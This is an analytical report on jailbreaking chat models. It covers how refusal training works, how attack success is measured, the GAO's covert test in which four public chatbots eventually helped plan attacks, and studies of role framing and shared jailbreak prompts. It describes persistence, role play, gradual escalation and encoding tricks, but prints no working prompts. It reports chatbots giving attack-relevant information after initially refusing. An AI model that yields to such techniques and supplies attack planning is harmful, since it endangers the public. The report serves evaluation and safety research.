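# Jailbreaking Chat Models for Dangerous Technical Instructions: Why Refusal Training Gives Way Under Persistent Prompting

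## How refusals are trained and how jailbreaks are counted

A chat model is a large language model, a program that writes text one short fragment (a token) at a time, that a developer has further trained to converse and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. Developers also use refusal training to teach these models to decline requests they consider harmful, including requests for instructions to build weapons. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes a model give content its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks take technical skill, but others take little more than persistence. The user asks again, gives another reason for asking, or works up to the request gradually. No current generative AI system is immune to this kind of misuse, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office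 (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### What training changes

A model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Any chemistry, biology and engineering in that text shapes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A developer can try to remove hazardous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for text related to biological threats. A list of terms was used to flag suspect documents, which a small classifier then checked. The filtering took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The method suits knowledge that few ordinary users need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, because there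 the developer wants to control what the model tells a user more than what it has learned.

Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer writes or generates example responses, pairs harmful prompts with refusals, mixes these pairs into a larger set of ordinary ones, and trains the model to imitate all the responses. For a prompt x and a target response y, training minimises the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of y, where π is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. This makes refusals more probable after harmful prompts and other responses less probable, but no term in the sum erases what the model learned earlier.

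*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that training data with only about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) sets out a version of the training objective that multiplies the loss on harmful prompts by a coefficient α and the loss on benign ones by 1 − α. A larger α puts more weight on refusals, which favours safety at some risk to usefulness.

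Preference training usually follows, in which the model learns from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. *RISA* (2026) traces the main variants. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, used human rankings to train a separate reward model, then used reinforcement learning to make the chat model score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. To teach refusal this way, a developer needs pairs in which the refusal is the preferred response. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) considered human-written refusals but settled on ones the model itself produced under a special instruction. The rejected response can be the answer the model gave before.

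Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of how much of the training data a single safety dataset supplies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces its recipe of 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the recipe, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

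Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured what those stages did to the 7-billion-parameter version. They gave the model each harmful request in the SORRY-Bench test set once and had another model label the answers. After pretraining, the base model gave answers labelled unsafe to 39.0% of the requests. The other 61% were not necessarily refusals, since the labelling rule also counts an answer with no substantive help as safe. The ordinary chat version's unsafe rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose with DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. In the developers' own table in *Olmo 3* (2025), refusal accuracy on a different test, WildGuard-Test, improved with DPO from 98.8% to 99.8%. Because the two tests use different prompts and labelling, changes of about a point in either direction mean little.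 The large effect is the fall from 39.0%, most of which came from imitating examples during supervised fine-tuning.

Even after training, a model refuses a given prompt only with some probability, because chat products normally draw each token at random from the model's distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment that ran the same prompts through several models with five random seeds. At temperature 1.0, between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal under one seed and an answer under another. Between 5% and 12% still flipped at temperature 0, partly because of small hardware differences and partly because the labelling was inconsistent. The unstable prompts were borderline, and requests about dangerous devices are often borderline too.

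### Why dangerous devices are a hard case

Reaction chemistry, electronics and metalworking are taught in school courses, engineering degrees and trade manuals. A model that refused every question about them would be useless to students of these subjects and to people who work safely with hazardous materials for a living. The decision to answer therefore has to depend on the user's intent and the level of detail rather than on the topic.

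Refusal training has relied on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this makes it brittle, because the model learns when to refuse but not what makes an answer unsafe. They illustrate this with o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model. Two prompts asked for the same information about pyrotechnics, but only the second hinted that the user wanted to use it. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. This is a single example, chosen to motivate a new method, but it shows that a hint about purpose can change the model's response even when the information requested is the same.

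Their alternative judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product h × s. A seriously unsafe answer receives no reward however helpful it is, while a high-level explanation, or a refusal that points to something useful, can still receive a substantial reward. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, and the threshold became "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting count against an answer, but a general overview does not. Intent still matters, since the model should refuse a user who openly states a wish to do harm, even when the policy otherwise allows the information.

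Level of detail is a better criterion than intent because the developer can inspect an answer but not a motive, though detail is still a matter of degree. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of prompts in which the task stayed the same while the stated purpose ranged from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently within a set. Some changed their response after a minor paraphrase, and some gave unsafe answers that were abstract, which a rule that treats generality as a sign of safety would miss.

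### Layers of protection

A model's own refusal is only one safeguard against dangerous requests. Many companies add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts, answers or whole conversations and can block them. A company that runs its model as an online service can also suspend users whose conversations look dangerous. When GAO investigators covertly tested four public chatbots in spring 2026, they met refusals, removed content and suspensions, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). A suspension can come too late to withhold any answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

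A study of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, normally tests refusal training alone, but a study of a commercial service may test every layer of safeguards together without being able to separate their effects. When Latif and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, the provider blocked 37 and another 54 returned empty responses. The study scored all 91 as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 3.4%. Among the answers the judge read, the rate was 4.3%. The difference is small, but neither figure cleanly measures how well OpenAI trained the model to refuse. The 3.4% figure is the relevant one for judging what the public can obtain, but it can hide failures of refusal training.

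### Repeated attempts, role framing and gradual escalation

Let p be the probability that a model gives forbidden content in reply to a particular message, given the earlier conversation. Persistent users can request more replies to the same message, change the message, or change the conversation that precedes it.

A user makes repeated attempts by asking again in fresh conversations, with or without changes, until one attempt succeeds. If the wording stays the same, each attempt has the same chance p of success. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an example in which p is 1% and the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% over 90 attempts. The formula no longer applies once the user learns from each refusal and rewords the request,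 because p then changes between attempts.

In role framing, the user presents the request as coming from, or addressed to, a character or profession for whom an answer would seem proper. This changes the request's apparent purpose but not the information sought, so the method is directly relevant to the weakness that Yuan and colleagues describe.

In gradual escalation, the user starts with acceptable questions and moves within one conversation towards content that the model would refuse if asked for it directly. When the sensitive question comes, the model is predicting a reply to a long and so far cooperative exchange. GAO lists both role play and escalation among current techniques and says role play works particularly well in combination with others. To find out which technique made the model comply, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the rest fixed.

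### Three success rates from one set of results

Jailbreaks are usually measured by the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually give the share of *goals* an attacker reached, rather than the share of attacks that worked, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. It helps to distinguish three versions. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that worked. The rate per conversation is the share of conversations in which at least one attempt worked. The rate per request is the share of forbidden things the tester wanted for which at least one attempt worked, across every conversation spent on them.

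Suppose a tester tries each of four forbidden requests in three conversations, making one attempt per turn for four turns. The results below are invented, and each cell lists the turns on which the model complied.

| Request | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Successful attempts | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | turn 4 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
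| B | none | none | none | 0 of 12 | 0 of 3 |
| C | turn 2 | none | turns 3 and 4 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| D | none | turns 3 and 4 | none | 2 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
| All | | | | 6 of 48 | 4 of 12 |

The success rate is 12.5% per attempt, 33% per conversation and 75% per request, since three of the four requests succeeded at least once. All three rates are correct. A company estimating how often a single message succeeds might want the per-attempt rate, and a person assessing what a determined user can obtain needs the per-request rate.

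Limiting the number of turns changes all three rates. If the tester had ended each conversation after two turns, only the early success on request C would remain, and the rates would be 4% per attempt, 8% per conversation and 25% per request. Ending each conversation at its first success changes only the rate per attempt, which falls to 4 in 44, or 9%.

Published comparisons have mixed these measures. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method succeeded on a request if any of 392 sampled answers did, while the rival had only one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per draw would succeed at least once in 392 draws about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is stronger. Success rates can also mislead when the test set includes prompts that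 the model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activity from another widely used test set, and judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case.

### The judge

Studies may use a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model to judge whether an answer counts as a success. In the invented table, if a stricter judge found nothing useful in the three answers on request C, the success rate would fall to 6% per attempt and 50% per request.

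Real differences can be far larger. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages on 150 combinations of request and model. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of them as successes, while a language model that also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The gap arose because many answers did not attempt the task. Of the 50 final answers the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. How useful a real attempt must be before it matters is a separate question.

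Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Under the main judge that Latif and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had almost the same unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench, at 5.5% and 5.7%. Under the benchmark's own judge, the rates were 23.2% and 13.1%, which would make the small model much safer. The judges apply different rules about what counts as unsafe, so neither result simply corrects the other.

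A judge can be equally accurate on two systems with the same true success rate and still produce different measured rates. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge counts as successes and FPR is the share of failures it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of answers from each, but the measured rates can still be 60% and 46%. Their figures imply that the judge counts 30% of the failed attempts on the first system as successes, and 16% on the second.

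*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successes were also labeled successes by humans. The comparison somewhat favors JADES, because its team also built one of the datasets.

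Even JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed answers in that dataset as successes. That error rate is tolerable for a single attempt, but if errors were independent, twenty failed attempts at a request would produce at least one false success about 70% of the time. Real errors are probably less frequent on plain refusals and tend to repeat, so the true inflation should be smaller. It still grows with each additional attempt, so measuring the success rate per request over many attempts requires a more accurate judge than measuring it per attempt.

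## Tests and real cases with public chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and asked four public chatbots to help them plan attacks in the United States. All four resisted at some point, but all eventually supplied information that GAO judged useful to an attacker. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, describes tests of finished commercial products with whatever filters and monitoring the companies had running.

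### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to describe how commercial AI tools could be misused to threaten national security and the economy. The agency does not usually examine private products, but it did so here, without telling the companies that made them. Investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, the consumer models of that spring.

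GAO used two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill or injure many people and an attack on the power grid aimed at hurting the economy. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment once per platform. In the published results, GAO labels the platforms A, B, C and D and does not disclose which company each letter stands for.

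Press accounts disagree about the grid scenario. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that both platforms proposed a drone attack. GAO's table lists a vehicle bomb for A and B, a drone attack for C and a firearms attack for D, so the grid plans differed.

FedScoop reports that, besides naming a method, all four platforms suggested a specific location in a major US city. Two also suggested an exact date and time to act, and a third suggested only a season. Both platforms in the bombing scenario also suggested ways to avoid police attention, according to ABC News. Much of this is ordinary planning. Chatbots help people choose dates, compare places and read maps every day, and a model has little reason to refuse a request for help with any one of these tasks.

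### From refusal to answer

The refusals that reporters describe came in response to the more obviously dangerous requests. Both platforms in the bombing scenario declined at first but "eventually generated the requested information", according to GAO, as quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One of the grid platforms refused to explain how to acquire the necessary materials, but later did. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) describes a similar reversal in one of the bombing tests, where the platform at first refused detailed requests about the device itself.

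GAO attributes the change to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", so the investigators needed no new method. Each platform took less than 12 hours, though GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in an interview reported by FedScoop that the agency had submitted more than 300 prompts to one company's product. If all of those fell within the 12 hours, the investigators averaged at least one prompt every two and a half minutes or so. That is well within the reach of a motivated person, but it takes far more effort than asking a casual question.

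Some safeguards acted after the model had answered. Two platforms removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and a third suspended an account after testing ended. IBTimes UK adds that the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Either way, the investigators could already have read and copied the text. Removal and suspension can still interrupt a long project or alert a company to a dangerous customer, but a test that counts only whether the model gave the information does not measure these effects.

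GAO withheld the prompts, how it combined techniques and the instructions for the devices. Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that there had been "rigorous internal debate" over releasing the research, and that silence would have been like "putting your head in the sand". Withholding the methods keeps the report from serving as a manual and also prevents outside researchers from repeating the test, counting the failed attempts or working out which technique made the difference. GAO shared findings with the companies on request, but in October Anthropic was still asking for more detail so it could reproduce the results, according to the letter Scripps News quotes.

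### How GAO judged the plans viable

Investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. For the bombing scenario, Walsh told Cybernews, they showed the recipe to a bomb squad commander at a large city's fire department, who confirmed that it would detonate. Other experts told GAO that the grid attacks would have had an effect.

Expert review is a much stronger check than asking another language model whether an answer looks harmful, because an expert can catch a mistake that would make the instructions fail. It does not establish that a novice could follow them, and GAO did not claim that it did. The agency assessed whether the information could assist planning, not whether an attack would succeed. IBTimes UK notes that GAO altered some verification steps for safety and left some instructions untested. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but the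 short summary on its website describes "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm", which goes beyond what the auditors tested.

The plans contained mistakes. One map showed roads in the wrong place, and one plan did not account for high walls that would have made the targets hard to see, CBS News reports. A proposed date also did not match the public event it was meant for. The wrong date seems to conflict with Walsh's statement to Cybernews that the two bombing platforms were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. ABC News reports that the bombing plans included specific dates, and only two platforms gave exact dates, so the wrong one almost certainly came from a bombing platform. Walsh may have been referring only to the device instructions. If so, the models did better on technical material, which many books and websites repeat, than on the facts of a particular place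 and day.

A more serious complication is that investigators assembled the finished plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, as MeriTalk reports. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators, other research and GAO's analysis had added. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information an attacker could use. Both statements can be true, since an answer may be usable even if it doesn't supply the part of the plan that was hard to get.

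The same problem affects GAO's most quoted comparison, that the chatbots did in hours what could have taken weeks or months. GAO accepts that the details were not novel and that many are on the internet, but it argues that the chatbots added speed and could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. GAO observed the hours, but the weeks or months are an estimate because nobody timed a second team working without a chatbot. When Anthropic raised the missing comparison, GAO agreed that a controlled one would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK. The test therefore does not measure uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available sources.

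### What the companies replied

None of the four companies argued that its safeguards had held. According to CBS News, Anthropic accepted that a persistent enough user can extract harmful material from a chatbot by lying about why they want it, though it said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also said it uses several layers of protection because it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Layering is sensible, but GAO tested the layers together, as a customer would face them, and in each test they let harmful material through.

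In its reply, OpenAI referred to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. According to FedScoop, the document says a model should refuse if the conversation suggests that the user has an unlawful purpose, but may give the same information to someone else. A user who supplies an innocent context can therefore get the information without the model breaking the rule. OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's concession point to the same weakness, which is that the model has to infer a motive from text that the user controls. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar criticism of refusal training. Walsh concluded more broadly that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

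SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it applies different moderation to different customers and considers the paid, US-based accounts that GAO used a lower risk than free or foreign ones. Someone using Grok for free or from abroad might therefore have met stricter filters, so GAO's result may not apply to them. This is only modest reassurance, because an attacker in the United States can buy a subscription too.

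All four companies said that they had improved their products since the test. In the letter that Scripps News quotes, SpaceXAI claimed to have changed every layer of its system, including by training the model to refuse harmful requests "even when that intent is hidden". Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson made the same point about ChatGPT and cited considerable safety improvements in the GPT-6 models. About seven months passed between the tests and the report's release, long enough for OpenAI to move from one model generation to the next, so any audit at this pace will describe products that customers have partly stopped using.

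The products certainly changed, but the evidence that they became harder to misuse comes from the companies. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model acts more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when someone asks for help planning violence. That result is for agentic settings, where a model acts through software tools as well as writing replies. GAO's investigators used chatbots, so the result is only indirectly relevant to their test.

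OpenAI also ran a test that was closer to a repeat of GAO's. It gave GPT-6 Astra the prompts behind 325 ChatGPT responses that OpenAI had reviewed. The newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. It also refused the prompts behind the three original responses that OpenAI thought had broken its policies. GAO did not independently verify these results.

Replaying old prompts is a fair test of whether a known weakness remains, but it is weak evidence that the same investigators would fail today, because people who meet a new refusal reword the request or try another approach, as GAO's team did in the spring. There were also only three bad cases, and a model that still answered half of such prompts would refuse all three about one time in eight.

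### Three bad answers out of 325

FedScoop reports the three substandard responses, and IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI reviewed 325. If the three are among the 325, about 0.9% of the responses fell short by OpenAI's count. GAO still recorded that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack.

Walsh said one company's representatives told GAO that, of the answers to more than 300 prompts, about a third were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. He did not name the company, though the number of prompts fits OpenAI's total. This breakdown leaves no room for harmful answers, but the fractions are rounded. Three responses out of 325 are too few to change them, and could include the answers that mattered most. "That's almost showing off their safeguards", Walsh said, but he added that his team had still obtained what it was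 after.

OpenAI and GAO measured different things. OpenAI graded individual responses, which approximates the success rate per attempt. GAO assessed whether the whole effort had produced what an attacker would want, which is the success rate per request. With one request per platform, that rate could only be 0% or 100%. A user who needs one good answer can discard hundreds of refusals in an afternoon. If every response had an independent 0.9% chance of falling short, a run of 325 would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. The real responses were not independent, so this figure only illustrates the scale.

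OpenAI was judging its own product, and a stricter judge might have found more violations. The argument would still hold with ten times as many bad answers, because ChatGPT would have responded acceptably more than 90% of the time.

A low rate of bad responses can also coexist with a failed conversation because many parts of a plan are harmless on their own. If a user collects a location from one reply, a date from another and some general chemistry from a third, each reply might comply with the company's policy even though the combination does not. GAO withheld the exchanges, so how much this contributed to its results is unknown. It would explain why OpenAI wanted to know where each detail came from while GAO was content to look at the total. It also suggests that grading responses one at a time, as most benchmarks do, can miss what an auditor cares about. A safeguard that reviews whole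 conversations has a better chance of catching it, provided that the user does not spread the questions over several accounts or products.

### Rates, rankings and causes

GAO's result is strong evidence for the limited claim that, in spring 2026, patient investigators using techniques already in circulation could get information useful for a violent attack from each of four leading commercial chatbots. One success is enough to show that a product can fail, so criticisms about sample size do not weaken this conclusion, and it would hold even if some details of the plans were wrong.

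The test is much weaker evidence of how often a chatbot would fail. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. If each test had the same chance q of succeeding, four successes in four tests would have probability q⁴, which is below 5% whenever q is below about 0.47. On that assumption, a team like GAO's would have succeeded in roughly half of such tests or more. But the assumption treats four products and two quite different tasks as equally likely to produce a success. For any single platform there is just one success, which would be surprising only if the success rate were below about 5%. None of these figures applies to an ordinary user who gives up after two refusals.

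A ranking of the companies would not be useful even if GAO had published their names, because each platform was tested only once, two on one task and two on the other. Walsh said the grid plans had more errors. Those plans also depended more on local geography, so the errors may reflect the task rather than the models. Random assignment prevented the investigators from giving a favoured product the easier task, but with only two platforms per task it could not even out the differences between them.

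The cause of the failures is just as hard to determine. A model might have answered because the user gave a false purpose, the conversation had drifted by small steps, one of many sampled responses happened to comply, or its policy allowed that answer. In a commercial product, a safeguard classifier may also have missed something it was meant to block. Covert investigators are trying to get answers, so they have no reason to test these causes one at a time. Walsh's explanation is that these products are built to assist and cannot tell good motives from bad. This fits what Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, but it is still an outsider's diagnosis.

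Hassan said that a terrorist can log on to a platform and within 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. This omits the investigators' own contribution to the plans and GAO's caution that the time depends partly on the user's experience. Her proposals do not depend on so strong a claim. She has called for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates and the reporting of illegal activity to the police, and intends to hold one of the Senate homeland security committee's first hearings of the new Congress on AI risks. GAO made no recommendations. Its reports usually direct them to federal agencies, and this one concerned private companies.

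### Attackers who used chatbots

Authorities say gunmen also used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, ABC News reports. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal case against OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. Uthmeier says the chatbot advised the suspect on preparing the attack, including the choice of ammunition, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Чат-боты OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI и Google выдали аудиторам Конгресса США сведения*.

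This is a prosecutor's accusation, and it involves firearms, not an improvised device. Neither account describes the suspect overcoming a refusal. There may not have been one, because hunters and sport shooters often ask about ammunition and a model has little reason to turn them away. If so, the product would have given the same information to anyone, and better resistance to jailbreaks would not have changed its answers. Only a safeguard that detected the suspect's intentions from the rest of his conversations might have changed them.

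In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model's help and failed, ABC News reports. The model may have refused effectively, or it may have given competent answers to people who lacked the parts, workshop or skill to use them. GAO's test covered only obtaining the information, not the practical difficulties that a real attacker has to solve. Walsh similarly said that the chatbots he tested could draw up a plan but could not go to the store.

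## Experiments on role framing and persuasion

Controlled experiments keep the request fixed and change only the words around it, so they can separate the techniques that GAO's investigators combined. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two hypotheses when GPT-4 was a few months old, and many researchers who run such experiments still use them to explain their results, although the models in that study are now outdated.

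### Two hypotheses from 2023

The first hypothesis, competing objectives, starts from the fact that developers train one model to do several things. It should continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. Wei and colleagues point to the objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In simplified form, training maximises the average of

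r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + γ log π(z)

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, z is a piece of ordinary pretraining text, and β and γ are weights. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Only the reward score can carry a preference for refusing, and the same score also favours helpful answers. A refusal therefore has to outweigh other behaviour that training rewards, and the user's wording can add weight to the other side.

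The second hypothesis, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining includes far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may be able to follow a request in an unusual form without having seen an example of refusing one in that form.

The hypotheses make different predictions. If objectives compete, an instruction that conflicts with refusing should produce more answers than a similar instruction that leaves room to refuse. Making the model larger should not help, because the conflict is in the training objective. If the problem is that safety training doesn't cover some inputs, an unusual input should work only on a model capable enough to interpret it, so a stronger model could be easier to jailbreak than a weaker one.

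Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even a poor one. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

Two attacks added harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply, and an ordinary refusal would break those instructions. GPT-4 answered seven requests under the first attack and eight under the second. With control instructions that a refusal could satisfy, it answered two and none, respectively. Claude resisted the first attack completely but answered five requests under the second, against none under its control. The numbers are small, but the controls make this better evidence for competing objectives than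 a high success rate alone would be.

To test the coverage hypothesis, the models were sent requests in a standard text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude 38%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%. Most of its other replies were unclear because it could not follow the encoded text. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here because it was less capable, as mismatched generalization predicts.

The strongest attacks combined both ideas. The best success rates were 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude, and 93% and 89% on 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. These results do little to show which hypothesis is right. For each of the 32 original requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model, but this does not measure how well any single attack performed.

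Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data or the models' weights, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation". Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called competing objectives and mismatched generalization a "prominent hypothesis" and considered the reasons for failure insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes to test mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time, reasoning that refusal training did not cover the combination. A successful attack would be consistent with mismatched generalization, but also with competing objectives if each technique added more pressure to answer.

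### Why a role can outweigh a refusal

Competing objectives may explain why role framing works. Developers reward chat models for staying in character because users want stories, language practice and mock interviews. They also reward models for helping people with a legitimate reason to ask. A role can therefore give the model two rewarded reasons to answer, while the user leaves out the harmful purpose that would be the only reason to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as a case of competing objectives.

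The results from Claude v1.3 complicate this explanation. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. The most effective role-play prompt from a popular sharing site worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, but on none with Claude. If the training objective were the only problem, extra training examples should not have blocked the prompt so completely. Gaps in the examples must have mattered too, so role framing probably exploits both weaknesses.

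After the fix, Claude refused even a harmless control request when it came inside the same role-play prompts. This suggests that the training taught it to reject the prompts themselves, with little regard for the requests inside them. Claude remained vulnerable to other methods.

### Jailbreak prompts in circulation

Wei and colleagues designed most of their own attacks, while Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected attacks that people were sharing online. The title comes from an early, widely copied prompt in which users ask ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. The team gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Users had presented 1,405 as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

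Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 79% did so only once, though 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for games and stories. A role-play filter that catches the jailbreaks will therefore tend to catch the games as well.

To measure success, the team took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families of similar jailbreaks. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted, and asked each combination five times, which made 107,250 attempts per model. The table gives the success rate per attempt for selected topics, alongside the rate for questions asked without a jailbreak.

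| Topic | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, jailbreak | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 1.3% | 54.4% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 9.3% | 62.3% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 97.3% | 91.0% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | 44.2% | 68.5% |

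Across the six models tested, political lobbying had the highest success rate, at 85.5%, and Shen and colleagues call it the most vulnerable topic. But both OpenAI models answered nearly every lobbying question without a jailbreak, which undermines that description. The jailbreak prompts slightly reduced the rate, partly because some of them assigned a role unrelated to the question. The prompts had the most effect where the models normally refused. On illegal activity and physical harm, the topics closest to dangerous devices, the typical prompt raised the success rate from about one in eight or less to around half. The most effective prompt reached at least 99% on every topic with both OpenAI models.

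A sample of shared prompts could exaggerate how well jailbreaks work, because people copy the ones that succeed. Shen and colleagues tested this with 129 prompts from smaller families on GPT-3.5. Their average success rate was 64.4%, only a little below that of the popular prompts, so popularity does not explain much of the result. The study cannot isolate the effect of role framing, however. The prompts averaged 555 tokens and often combined a character with direct orders, false claims about the model and demands about format. Because the study was observational, these elements were not assigned at random.

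Smaller families of prompts stayed in circulation for 42 days on average and larger ones for 208. One of the five most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days. To check whether the popular prompts still worked, the researchers also ran them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The best prompt's success rate fell from almost 100% to 47.7%.

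Over the same period, the success rate for plain questions barely moved, from 41.0% to 41.6%. By November, a typical jailbreak prompt was much less effective than just asking. The November version also refused simple arithmetic when it came inside one of the disabled prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts. The underlying weakness was still there, since automatic rewording brought the average success rate back up to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate to as much as 86%.

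### A randomised test of persuasion

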